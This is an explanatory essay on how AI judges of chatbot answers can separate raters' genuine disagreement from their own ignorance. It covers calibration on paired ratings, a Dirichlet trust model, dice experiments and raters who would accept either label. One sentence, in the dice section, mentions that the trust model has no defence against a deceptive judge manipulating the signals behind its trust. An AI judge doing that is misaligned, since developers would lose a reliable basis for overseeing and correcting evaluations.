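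The instructions given to raters can determine whether a judge should predict a single label or a distribution. Baan and colleagues' 2024 paper discusses a distinction between descriptive instructions, which invite raters to express their own beliefs, and prescriptive ones, which ask everyone to apply one standard. If raters disagree under prescriptive instructions, some of them have misapplied the standard, so a single label is the right target. Under descriptive instructions, the range of beliefs is the information the developer asked for, so the judge should predict the distribution.

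The developer in the previous section also has to choose which of the two models to release, and a distribution alone doesn't make that choice. Baan and colleagues describe a text classifier as two components, a model that produces probabilities and a rule that turns them into a decision. The usual rule picks the most probable label, so a judge that predicts the distribution correctly also supplies the majority label. The developer still has to decide whether to count items or individual ratings. If one model wrote answer A on all 100 items in the example, it wins 100% of the items but 80% of the ratings. Either figure could appear on a leaderboard as a "win rate".

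The hardest objection to answer is that a single distribution doesn't show how uncertain the judge is about it, as with the two judges that both output 0.5. Baan and colleagues attribute this to standard training, which produces one function from texts to probabilities and no estimate of how reliable that function is. Li and colleagues concede that their judge's probabilities express the raters' disagreement rather than the judge's own uncertainty. Expressing both might require a distribution over possible values of *p*, which they expect would make training considerably more complicated.

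Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the judge gives "harmful" a probability of 0.15. It may have good evidence that 15% of the pool would object, or it may be unsure, with a 75% chance that the share is 5% and a 25% chance that it is 45%, which also averages 15%. The developer who weighs expected losses can treat the two cases alike and show the answer in both, because those losses depend only on the average. But if she has promised users never to show an answer that 20% of people would call harmful, showing it keeps the promise in the first case and has a 25% chance of breaking it in the second. Baan and colleagues conclude that the predicted distribution should represent variation among people, and that developers should estimate the model's chance of error separately.

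## The case for predicting the judge's own error

The main reason for a judge to also estimate its own error is that a prediction of 0.5 can reflect either a divided pool or the judge's own ignorance, and a developer who can ask for more human ratings needs to know which. If the judge has good evidence that the pool splits evenly between two answers, about half her users will prefer the other answer whichever she shows, and another rating won't help. If the judge has evidence that the pool is unanimous, but not about which answer it prefers, a single rating reveals the preferred answer and raises the expected share of satisfied users from 50% to 100%.

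Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. It matters to someone who can postpone the decision or gather more information, as a developer with human raters can.

A forecast of the majority label doesn't reliably show the judge's ignorance either. With a panel of three, a judge with good evidence of a 60/40 split for A should report a confidence of 0.648 in A. So should a judge that sees a 64.8% chance that everyone in the pool prefers A and a 35.2% chance that everyone prefers B. Forecasting the majority of the whole pool removes this ambiguity, but a judge can be sure that most people prefer A without knowing whether 55% or 100% do.

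### Three meanings of "error"

A judge's error can mean that it misses the pool's majority, that it differs from a randomly chosen rater, or that its predicted distribution is far from the true one. Three invented judges show how these come apart. All of them pick A:

- **The informed judge** has conclusive evidence that the pool splits 60/40 for A, and reports 0.6.
- **The guessing judge** gives a 60% chance to everyone choosing A and a 40% chance to everyone choosing B, and also reports 0.6.
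- **The half-informed judge** is sure that most people choose A, but thinks a 60% share and a 100% share equally likely. It reports 0.8.

If their beliefs are well founded, their expected errors are:

| Meaning of error | Informed | Guessing | Half-informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the pool's majority | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Chance of differing from a random rater | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
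| Expected distance from the true share | 0 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The chance of differing from a random rater is the same for the informed judge and the guessing one, so a developer can't use it to find out which of them needs help. The chance of missing the majority differs between those two, but it is zero for the half-informed judge, which can't distinguish a minority of 40% from no minority at all. That difference could matter a great deal, for example to a developer who has promised to withhold any answer that 20% of people find harmful. Of the three measures, only the distance from the true share is zero for the informed judge and positive for the other two judges.

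Lail uses this third meaning. He adds up the gaps between the predicted and true shares over all the labels. This distance runs from 0 to 2, and with two labels it is twice the figure in the table. A judge that correctly predicts how a divided pool splits has an error of zero. The judge's epistemic uncertainty is its forecast of this distance, made without seeing the true distribution.

### Why one rating per item is not enough

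The judge that learned to report 0.6 from one rating on each of 10,000 items could not have learned that raters split 60/40 on each item. The totals would have been the same if all raters had preferred A on 6,000 items and B on the other 4,000, and a judge that couldn't distinguish the two groups would still have learned to report 0.6.

The even split is the clearest example. Raters could split 50/50 on every item, or they could all choose A on half the items and all choose B on the other half. If the judge cannot tell the items apart, single ratings look the same in both cases, half A and half B, however many the judge gets. Having two raters per item reveals the difference, because they agree half the time in the first case and always in the second.

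*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone needs a cast. For the scans it gives a 50% chance, a second doctor's independent opinion on each would show whether the scans are ambiguous or the model can't recognise clear cases.

Pairs also measure everything between these extremes. Take a group of items that the judge treats alike, and let *p̄* be the average share of the pool choosing A and *V* the variance of that share from item to item. On one item with share *p*\*, two independent raters both choose A with probability *p*\*². Averaged over the group, this becomes

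$$\Pr(\text{both choose A}) = \bar p^{\,2} + V$$

In the 100-item example, a judge that can't tell the items apart should always report 0.8. Both raters choose A on 68% of the items (all of the unanimous half and 36% of the split half). Subtracting 0.8² = 0.64 leaves a variance of 0.04. Its square root, 0.2, is how far the judge's report is from the true share on every item.

This doesn't take much data. With two ratings on each of 400 such items, the estimate of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.01. The raters have to be drawn independently from the pool, though. If the same two like-minded people label everything, they will agree too often, and the estimate of the judge's own error will be too high.

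### Training on pairs of ratings

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build this test into training. Their model predicts the labels of two raters for each item, and it sees the first rater's label before it predicts the second's. They compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which only helps if the student doesn't already know it. The more the first label changes the model's prediction, the less the model knew about the distribution. For label A, the estimated variance is

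$$V = \hat p(A)\,\bigl[\hat p(A \mid \text{first rater chose A}) - \hat p(A)\bigr]$$

In the 100-item example, seeing one rater choose A should raise the predicted probability that the next rater chooses A from 0.8 to 0.85, because that choice is slightly more likely on a unanimous item. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, as before. If every item split 80/20, the first rating would leave the prediction at 0.8.

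Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs of labels exactly when it has a property they call second-order calibration. Its probabilities must match the average shares among items it treats alike, and its variances must match how much the true shares vary around those averages. They also prove that, for at least 95% of the items to which such a model assigns a given variance *V*, the true share is within √(*V*/0.05) of the prediction. This bound is useful only when the variance is small. A variance of 0.0005 puts the true share within 10 percentage points of the prediction, but a variance of 0.04 puts it only within 89 points.

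One test of the method used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by at least 50 people. Two networks predicted what share of people would put a picture in each of ten classes, such as "truck" or "deer". The better network estimated that its squared error, summed over the classes, would average 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. The other estimated 0.052, but its actual error was 0.068.

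A common alternative is to train several networks and treat the differences between them as a measure of ignorance. Eight networks combined this way had an estimated error of 0.014, but their actual error was 0.053. Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each picture. The eight networks' actual error rose to 0.148, but the estimate stayed at 0.014. The better pair-trained network had an estimated error of 0.153 and an actual error of 0.150. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that separately trained networks can converge on the same prediction while a fixed amount of ignorance remains, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

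Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π. Their method filtered out false statements at least as well as the alternatives they tried, but some of the model's confidence ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. A few exceeded 10,000, mostly when the sampled sentence was malformed. They attribute this to how hard it is to make calibrated predictions about pairs of whole sentences. A judge choosing between two answers should be easier to calibrate, because there are only four possible pairs of labels.

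### More than two ratings per item

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of ratings. Their model predicts a mixture of rating distributions, such as "half of the items like this one are unanimously A and half are unanimously B". They call the model higher-order calibrated if, among the items that receive a given prediction, the true distributions occur in the predicted proportions. The model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average real disagreement on those items.

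The number of ratings this takes depends on the measure of disagreement. Two per item are enough for 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the rate at which two raters differ. Entropy needs more because it depends on more than the mixture's mean and variance.

One version of Ahdritz and colleagues' method works on a finished model, so it would suit a developer who can't retrain her judge. She would group items by the judge's output, collect several ratings on a sample from each group, and use the mix of label shares she observes in each group as the new prediction for that group. Ahdritz and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10H with an ordinary image classifier. The classifier's estimates of disagreement improved as they used more ratings per picture, with a clear gain beyond two.

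The pictures with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects at odd angles or closely cropped, but people still found them easy to identify. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were generally blurred or ambiguous. They also included a photograph of a cat in someone's hands that looked clear but had divided the raters.

Both research groups' methods need several independent ratings on at least some items, and both estimate errors for groups of items that the model treats alike. If raters agree 90% of the time on the items that a judge scores at 0.5, the developer learns that most of those items have a clear answer that the judge is missing, but not what the answer is on any of them or which few items divide people.

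### Lail's model

Lail's model, published in September 2026, starts from the judge's prediction and adds whatever ratings an item already has. It needs no access to the judge's internal workings.

The model represents what is known about an item's rating distribution with a *Dirichlet* distribution, a probability distribution over possible rating distributions. With two labels, it has two parameters, which behave like counts of ratings. Dirichlet(3, 2) represents about as much evidence as three ratings of A and two of B. Its mean probability for A is 3/5 = 0.6, and its total evidence is the sum of the parameters, 5.

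Before anyone has rated the item, all the evidence comes from the judge. The model multiplies the judge's predicted distribution by the *trust*, *λ*, which is the number of ratings the prediction counts as. Lail calls these imaginary ratings pseudo-labels. If the judge predicts 60/40, a trust of 5 pseudo-labels gives the belief Dirichlet (3, 2), and a trust of 100 gives Dirichlet (60, 40).

Real ratings are then simply added. Writing *q̂* for the judge's prediction and *c* for the tally of ratings, the updated belief is

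$$p \mid c \;\sim\; \text{Dirichlet}(\lambda \hat q + c)$$

Suppose eight people rate the item, six choosing A and two choosing B. Dirichlet (3, 2) becomes (9, 4), and its mean for A rises from 0.60 to 0.69. Dirichlet (60, 40) becomes (66, 42), and its mean for A rises only from 0.60 to 0.61.

A regression sets how much to trust each of the judge's predictions, without changing the predictions themselves. Its inputs include how much the prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, the judge's stated confidence, and how closely the item resembles items that already have ratings. Its weights are the ones that make the collected ratings most probable, so if ratings of unfamiliar items tend to fall far from the judge's predictions, predictions for such items get less trust.

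The argument from pairs applies here too. If the judge predicts 0.6, the probability that a single rater chooses A is 0.6 whatever the trust, so an item with one rating doesn't help estimate the trust. Two raters would agree 60% of the time if the trust were 5, but only 52.5% if it were 100. Lail says developers can separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the labels they have already collected, but this requires a reasonable number of items to have at least two labels.

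Finally, the model splits the total uncertainty in two:

$$\underbrace{H(m)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here *m* is the mean of the belief and *H* is entropy. The aleatoric part is the entropy of the rating distribution, averaged over the belief. The epistemic part is the expected information that one more rating *y* would give about the true distribution *p*.

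For a belief with whole-number parameters (*a*, *b*), the aleatoric part is easy to calculate by hand. Let *h<sub>n</sub>* stand for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)] = h_{a+b} - \frac{a}{a+b}\,h_a - \frac{b}{a+b}\,h_b$$

For Dirichlet (3, 2), this is 2.283 − 0.6 × 1.833 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.583 nats, the unit of entropy when one uses natural logarithms. The total is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673 nats, which leaves 0.090 for the epistemic part. The same calculation for Dirichlet (60, 40) gives very different parts of the same total:

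| | Dirichlet (3, 2) | Dirichlet (60, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share for A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.583 | 0.668 |
| Epistemic part | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| Chance of missing the pool's majority | 31% | 2% |
| Chance of differing from a random rater | 40% | 40% |
| Expected distance from the true share | 17 points | 4 points |

The last three rows can all be calculated from the same beliefs, so a developer who has the full belief can calculate whichever kind of error she cares about. The total uncertainty would not help her choose between these items. Even for Dirichlet (3, 2), which rests on the equivalent of five ratings, the epistemic part is only 13% of the total, so differences in how much raters disagree can easily hide differences in epistemic uncertainty.

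### The dice experiment

Checking such estimates requires the true rating distribution, which is never available for human raters. Lail avoids this problem by using three-sided dice, where the chances of the three faces stand in for the rating distribution and each roll stands in for one rating. The judge predicted how 100 rolls of each of 500 dice would turn out. It read descriptions that gave no information, weak information (only that the die was weighted), directional information or strong information. The level of information did not depend on how biased the die was. Lail then showed the judge between zero and ten rolls of each die.

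He compared the two estimates with the true disagreement, meaning the entropy of the die's real chances, and with the true error, meaning the distance between those chances and the updated prediction. The rank correlations, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched perfectly, were:

| Estimate | With true disagreement | With true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic | 0.08 | 0.66 |

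Each estimate followed its own target and was nearly unrelated to the other. As Lail revealed more rolls, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, slightly below the true average of 0.892.

Total uncertainty also predicted the true error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57. Lail attributes this to the judge predicting equal chances when it had no information, which made its most uncertain predictions also its least informed. The experiment is stronger evidence that the two parts of uncertainty can be separated than that separating them predicts error much better than the total does.

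The judge's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not follow its error at all sensibly:

| Description of the die | Average error (0 to 2) | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

In Lail, the judge was most confident when it had no information and had little confidence when its predictions were almost perfect. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (a correlation of 0.22). With no information, the judge may have been confident that equal chances were the best forecast it could make, which was true, rather than that the die was fair. A request for "confidence" doesn't specify which kind of error the judge should consider.

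Consistency was no better as a guide. When the descriptions contained no information, three wordings of the prompt produced predictions that agreed to about the fourth decimal place, although their average error was 0.53. Running a judge several times and checking whether the results agree would not have revealed this error.

Lail gave the regression information it wouldn't have in practice, namely which of the four kinds of description each die had. That label alone separates the almost perfect predictions from the poor ones, and probably accounts for much of the 0.66. A developer would have to estimate familiarity from cruder signals, such as an item's similarity to others. On ChaosNLI, where Lail tests which items to escalate, the estimated trust was nearly the same for every item, so this part of the model has not yet been tested on human ratings.

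It is also unclear how much the formal updating adds. Lail reports that using a formula to add revealed rolls to the judge's prediction works better than showing the judge the rolls and asking for a new prediction. But in his figures the judge does slightly better, with an average error of 0.258 compared with 0.262 for the formula. Without the information about the descriptions, the formula's error rises to 0.307.

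The experiment used one judge model and one prompt design. Dice are also much simpler than people, because rolls are independent and follow the die's fixed chances, while raters can misunderstand the instructions or change their minds. The Dirichlet distribution can't represent a belief that either 5% or 45% of people would object but nothing in between, although a mixture of the kind Ahdritz and colleagues use can. Lail adds that the model has no defence against a deceptive judge that manipulates the signals behind its trust.

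### Does the distinction depend on what one could find out?

A more basic objection is that no uncertainty is aleatoric in itself. In the die example from *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), physics would determine the result given enough detail about the throw, so the roll is random only in a model that leaves that detail out. Lail's "true" disagreement is therefore like the uncertainty left for someone who knows the die's bias but not how it was thrown.

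Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example from machine learning in which two classes overlap when measured on one feature but separate completely when measured on two. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting, and that changing the setting can turn one into the other.

This happens easily with human raters. In the earlier pool, where all the doctors and 20% of the laypeople choose A, the overall split is 60/40, with an entropy of 0.673 nats. If the judge learns whether the next rater is a doctor, the average entropy falls to 0.250. One fact about the rater removes more than half of the uncertainty that would remain however many ratings were collected. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) points out that the guidelines given to raters affect how much their answers vary, so better guidelines can reduce variation that researchers often call irreducible.

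Errors caused by the judge's own limits are just as hard to classify. If a model is too simple to learn some pattern in people's ratings, more ratings won't fix the resulting error. *Position* (2025) describes one school of thought that counts this error as aleatoric, because it persists within the chosen type of model, and another that doesn't, because a different model would remove it.

Young shows that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty can contradict the standard measure of it. Epistemic uncertainty is defined as whatever uncertainty more training data would remove, and it is measured by the information term that Lail also uses. Suppose a developer collects ratings only of cooking advice and wants to predict how people will label a legal answer. They will all choose the same label, but the cooking ratings provide no evidence about which one. By the standard measure, all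 0.693 nats of the judge's uncertainty are epistemic. A million more ratings of cooking advice would not reduce that uncertainty, but one rating of the legal answer would remove it. Young concludes that one has to specify which data could be collected before calling any uncertainty reducible.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises an argument by Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different ideas. They propose starting from a decision and the losses it could incur, then defining epistemic uncertainty as how much new data from a specified source should reduce the expected loss.

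An AI judge fits this approach fairly well, because the developer can specify the item, the pool, the instructions and the source of new data (more ratings of the same item). She can also calculate the expected benefit of another rating directly from Lail's model. For Dirichlet (3, 2), one more rating should reduce the expected squared error, summed over both labels, from 0.080 to 0.067. For Dirichlet (60, 40), the reduction is less than 0.0001. If the developer could also find out each rater's profession, she would have to recalculate both figures.

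## Whether raters' disagreement is genuine

A developer who wants to reduce disagreement has to know what causes it. Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's answer, and six call it helpful and four unhelpful. The four may have skimmed the answer or clicked the wrong button. They may have read the rubric differently, because it asks for "helpful" answers without saying whether a correct three-page answer counts. Or they may have guessed differently about facts the user's question leaves out. If a user asks how to get rid of a mole and the answer explains how to set a garden trap, its helpfulness depends on whether she meant the animal or the mark on her skin.

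Some disagreements would remain even with a precise rubric and full context. Raters may have different values, for instance about whether a chatbot should help someone write an anonymous complaint about a neighbour. Other raters may find both labels reasonable and pick one only because they have to choose one on the form.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two of these causes by name. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker means, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Different remedies work for different causes:

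| Cause of disagreement | More ratings of the item | A clearer rubric | More context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses of attention | Fixes the majority label, but not the shares | No | No |
| Vague rubric | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Missing context | No | Only by telling raters what to assume | Yes |
| Differing values | No | Only by imposing one standard | Rarely |
| Forced choice between reasonable labels | No | Yes, with an option for "either" | Sometimes |

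More ratings of the same item help only against lapses, and only if the developer wants the majority label. If 5% of ratings are slips that switch the label, an item on which all careful raters agree will settle at 95/5 however many people she asks. A 60/40 item will settle at 59/41, so slips distort the clearest items most. If check items with known answers reveal the slip rate *ε*, she can recover the true share *p* from the observed share *p*′:

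$$p = \frac{p' - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

If raters have a slip rate of 5%, an observed 59% becomes 60% after correction. Lee and colleagues use the same correction for an unreliable judge.

A clearer rubric can end a disagreement without changing any rater's mind. If the developer tells raters to mark every answer over 300 words as unhelpful, they will agree about long answers, but their ratings will reflect her opinion of length. If she gives the raters extra context, she has to give it to the judge too, because a judge can use only the information in the rating task, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They also doubt that better rubrics and more context can remove every disagreement about properties like helpfulness.

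### Raters who would accept either label

Guerdan and colleagues study what happens when raters find more than one label reasonable. A rater's *response set* contains all the labels she considers reasonable for an item. If the question is whether an answer is harmful, she may accept only yes, only no, or both. If she accepts both but the form allows only one answer, she has to drop one of the labels.

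The label a rater picks doesn't show whether they would also accept the other one. In an invented "torn" pool, many raters accept both labels, and those raters pick "no" three times in four. In an invented "divided" pool, no rater accepts both.

| | Torn pool | Divided pool |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only yes | 30% | 40% |
| Accept only no | 30% | 60% |
| Accept both | 40% | 0% |
| **Choose yes when forced** | **40%** | **40%** |
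| Find yes reasonable | 70% | 40% |
| Find no reasonable | 70% | 60% |

In the torn pool, 30% of people accept only yes. A quarter of those who accept both answers also choose yes, which adds 10 points and brings the total choosing yes to 40%.

In both pools, two randomly chosen raters give different labels 48% of the time. In the divided pool, every such pair really disagrees. But in the torn pool, 18% of all pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.3) consist of one rater who accepts only yes and one who accepts only no. The remaining 30 percentage points come from pairs who could have agreed on a label.

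The judge's three possible targets are the same in both pools. The majority label is "no", the rating distribution is 40% "yes" and 60% "no", and a judge that reports this distribution has no error left to predict. But scoring against a gold label marks a "yes" for the torn pool as wrong, even though 70% of people find "yes" reasonable and at most 70% find "no" reasonable.

Asking more people for a forced choice doesn't help. If a share *b* of the pool accepts both labels, and each of these people picks yes with probability *f*, then

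$$\text{find yes reasonable} = \text{choose yes} + (1-f)\,b$$

When 40% of raters choose "yes", the share who find "yes" reasonable could be anywhere from 40% (if nobody accepts both answers) to 100% (if everybody does). On the parachute item in ChaosNLI, 50 of the 100 raters chose "entailment", so between 50 and 100 of them may have found it reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no slips, forced choices determine their response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that each response set has its own option. A developer can fully specify a yes/no question by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

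The extra option makes agreement look worse. Two raters from the torn pool now give the same answer 34% of the time (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4²), down from 52%. Agreement between the experts in Zheng and colleagues' study also fell when ties counted. A developer who judges the quality of her data by raw agreement might remove the option and lose the only evidence that people were torn.

### Adding lapses of attention

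The rating model in Guerdan and colleagues' paper is a chain of two steps. A *forced-choice matrix* gives the probability that a rater with each response set picks each label. For the torn pool, the calculation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.25\\0&1&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.3\\0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the matrix stand for choosing yes and no. The columns stand for accepting only yes, only no, and both.

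An *error matrix* covers the earlier step, in which a careless rater may overlook a reasonable label or accept an unreasonable one. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the response set that a rater would consistently give with care from the one she actually gives. If 10% of raters slip, and a slip is equally likely to produce either of the other two response sets, the error matrix is

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.90&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

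Writing *θ* for the shares of careful response sets, *F* for the forced-choice matrix and *O* for the observed shares, the whole model is

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

If raters who accept both answers because of a slip also pick "no" three times in four, the torn pool and the divided pool both produce 40.25% "yes" with these slips. So the slips barely change the result and don't help to distinguish the pools. They matter more on an item for which every careful rater would accept only "no", because about 6% of raters will now choose "yes".

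The model assumes that all raters are equally likely to slip on a given item and that they all break ties the same way. Real raters probably vary in both respects.

### How forced choices can favour the wrong judge

An AI judge can also find more than one label reasonable, and it may break ties differently from people. Suppose two invented judges each label the torn pool's item many times. The accurate judge has the same mix of response sets as the raters, but it picks "yes" three times in four when it accepts both labels, so it chooses "yes" 60% of the time overall. The lucky judge never accepts both labels and chooses "yes" 40% of the time.

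The lucky judge scores perfectly against the forced choices, while the accurate judge gets the majority label wrong and misses the split by 20 percentage points. Now suppose the developer withholds any answer that at least half the pool could reasonably call harmful. The accurate judge correctly estimates this share at 70%, so a developer using that judge would withhold the answer. If she used the lucky judge, which estimates 40%, she would show it.

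The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tests how much this matters using nine commercial language models and eleven real rating tasks. Judges that Guerdan and colleagues selected by their agreement with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than judges they selected using response sets, though the paper's largest shortfall doesn't show the typical one. In one example in the guide to the paper's code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth by forced choices.

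Performance here means how well a judge does the job a developer wants it for. The preprint describes two such jobs. In content filtering, Guerdan and colleagues measure how often the judge and the pool would agree on whether to show or withhold an item. In prevalence estimation, they compare the share of outputs the judge would flag with the share the pool would flag.

A case study in the preprint shows where such shortfalls come from. It uses five models and Civil Comments, a dataset of comments that people rated for toxicity. The raters made forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume a probability *β* that someone who did not choose "toxic" would still have accepted it as reasonable. A comment counted as toxic if at least half the pool would accept that label.

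A higher *β* lowers the number of people who have to choose "toxic" before a comment counts as toxic. If everyone who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" accepts the label, the required share is (0.5 − *β*)/(1 − *β*). The second column below follows from this formula, and the other two give the share of filtering decisions on which a judge matched the pool:

| Assumed *β* | Raters who must choose "toxic" | Judge with the best majority-label agreement | Best judge for filtering |
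|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 17% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Ranking judges by their agreement with the majority label always put Claude Sonnet 3.5 first. That model was the right choice up to a *β* of 0.2, but at 0.3 it was about a third worse than Mistral Small.

Mistral Small is an odd winner, however, because it matched only 6% of the decisions at a *β* of 0 and all of them at 0.4. The most likely explanation is that it called almost every comment toxic, and that at 0.4 almost every comment in the sample counted as toxic. If so, a developer who filtered with it would withhold nearly everything. The case study shows that the ranking of judges can depend heavily on how often raters are torn, but nobody measured how often these raters were torn.

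The published result probably has a similar weakness, because the example in the code's guide also reconstructs people's response sets from forced choices, with *β* set to 0.4. If real raters are torn much less often than this assumes, the standard method of choosing a judge may do less damage than the published 31%.

### What the simulations add

Guerdan and colleagues also simulated raters, which let them vary one cause of disagreement at a time. When the task had an option for every response set, one rating per item was as useful for selecting a judge as three ratings per item when it didn't. Decisions to show or withhold an item based on a single rating differed from the pool's decisions on 30% of items. That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary items, because the simulation made every mix of response sets equally likely, including many close to the threshold.

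Slips affected the choice of judge less than tie-breaking by people and judges did, even when 30% of ratings contained an error. Guerdan and colleagues explain that slips affect only the human ratings, so every judge is compared with the same noisy ratings. Tie-breaking affects both the human ratings and the judges' ratings, and can help one judge while hurting another. But slips did distort estimates of how many outputs had a property such as toxicity, particularly when they favoured one label.

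### Asking a better question

The paper's main advice is to give raters an option for every response set, or to let them tick every label they find reasonable. A developer can then compare the share of raters who accept each label with the share of the judge's runs that accept it, using the average squared difference. For the torn pool, this score is 0 for the accurate judge and 0.05 for the lucky one, which ranks them correctly.

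Many developers already have forced-choice data and can't repeat the whole study. For them, the guide to the code suggests collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 cases, which is enough to estimate the link between the two reasonably well. Alternatively, they can repeat the comparison for several values of *β*, as in the case study, and check whether the same judge performs best each time.

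If neither is practical, the guide recommends comparing the full distributions of forced choices with Jensen–Shannon divergence. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence gives different results depending on which distribution is the reference. In the case study with *β* at 0, one choice of reference selected Sonnet 3.5, which matched 61% of the decisions, and the other selected Mistral Small, which matched 6%. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it treats the two distributions symmetrically. But it would still favour the lucky judge over the accurate one, because it uses only forced choices.

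One objection to response sets is that raters might tick every box. The guide answers that forcing them to choose would only hide their uncertainty. That seems right for a filter, where the developer wants to know how many people could reasonably object. It is less convincing when she has to choose which of two answers to show. People in the torn pool who accept both labels still pick "no" three times in four, and this may be a weak preference rather than a habit. Response sets alone would not record that preference. She could ask raters to pick one label first and then tick any others they find reasonable.

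The extra question takes some effort. According to the guide, response sets may even save raters time on simple questions, since they no longer have to agonise over a tie, but could slow them down when there are many labels. Which effect is larger in practice is still an open question.

### Scores on a numerical scale

When people give scores instead of labels, one can split the variance of a new rating *y* into three parts. In Lail, each rater has a score that she would settle on if she had unlimited time, and each actual rating adds some noise to it. Then

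$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\bar\sigma^2}_{\text{within-rater noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\tau^2]}_{\text{between-rater difference}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(m)}_{\text{ignorance of the mean}}$$

Here *σ̄*² is the average variance of repeated ratings by the same person, *τ*² is the variance of people's settled scores, and *m* is the average settled score in the pool. Only the last part of the formula is epistemic.

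Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, people's settled scores for an answer have a variance of 1 and each rating adds noise with a variance of 1. If eight people have each rated the answer once and there is no other evidence, the estimated mean has a variance of 2/8 = 0.25, and the three variances add up to 2.25. With 32 people, the variance of the estimated mean falls to about 0.06 and the total to about 2.06. The total stays above 2 however many people rate the answer.

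Now compare a second pool in which everyone would settle on the same score, but each rating has a noise variance of 2. If each person rates the answer once, the scores vary by the same amount as before, although nobody really disagrees. To tell the pools apart, the developer has to ask the same people twice:

| Average squared difference between | Real differences | Only noise |
|---|---|---|
| Two ratings by different people | 4 | 4 |
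| Two ratings by the same person | 2 | 4 |

Half the figure in the bottom row is the noise variance. Subtracting it from half the figure in the top row gives the variance of people's settled scores, which is 1 in the first pool and 0 in the second.

Lail doesn't need to separate noise from the differences between people's settled scores, because a forecast of one new rating depends only on the sum of the two. The separation matters to a developer who wants to improve her ratings, because giving people more time could reduce the noise but wouldn't bring their settled scores closer together.

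Repeat ratings estimate the mean less precisely than ratings from new people, so she should collect them on only a sample of items. In the first pool, the mean of 40 ratings has a variance of 0.05 if 40 people rate the item once and 0.075 if 20 people rate it twice. She should also leave time between the two ratings, because people who remember their first score may repeat it, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

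With yes/no labels, a rater may change her answer on a repeat rating because she accepts both labels or because one of her ratings was a slip. If the people in the torn pool who accept both labels choose afresh each time, 37.5% of them, or 15% of the whole pool, will change their answer on a second attempt. A pool in which nobody is torn would show almost the same rate of changed answers if about 8% of its ratings were slips. Check items with an obvious answer can help distinguish the two cases, since raters should sometimes slip on them but should not be torn. But a person who always says "no" when torn never changes her answer, so only asking for her response set would reveal that she accepts both labels.

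### Who is in the pool

The rating distribution depends on who is in the pool, as with the doctors and laypeople earlier. Guerdan and colleagues let the developer choose the pool, which could be all the users in a region, one demographic group, or specialists such as licensed radiologists. As an example of why the choice matters, they cite work by Goyal and colleagues (2022) on how judgments of toxicity depend on cultural context.

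Two groups can label an answer differently without having different values. Suppose a company's users respond like the torn pool, so 40% call an answer harmful. Its moderators have the same response sets, but they are trained to flag an answer when in doubt, so those who accept both labels choose "harmful" three times in four. Then 60% of the moderators call the answer harmful, and the majority label flips. An analyst with only forced choices could easily conclude that moderators are stricter than users, although 70% of each group find "harmful" reasonable and 70% find "harmless" reasonable.

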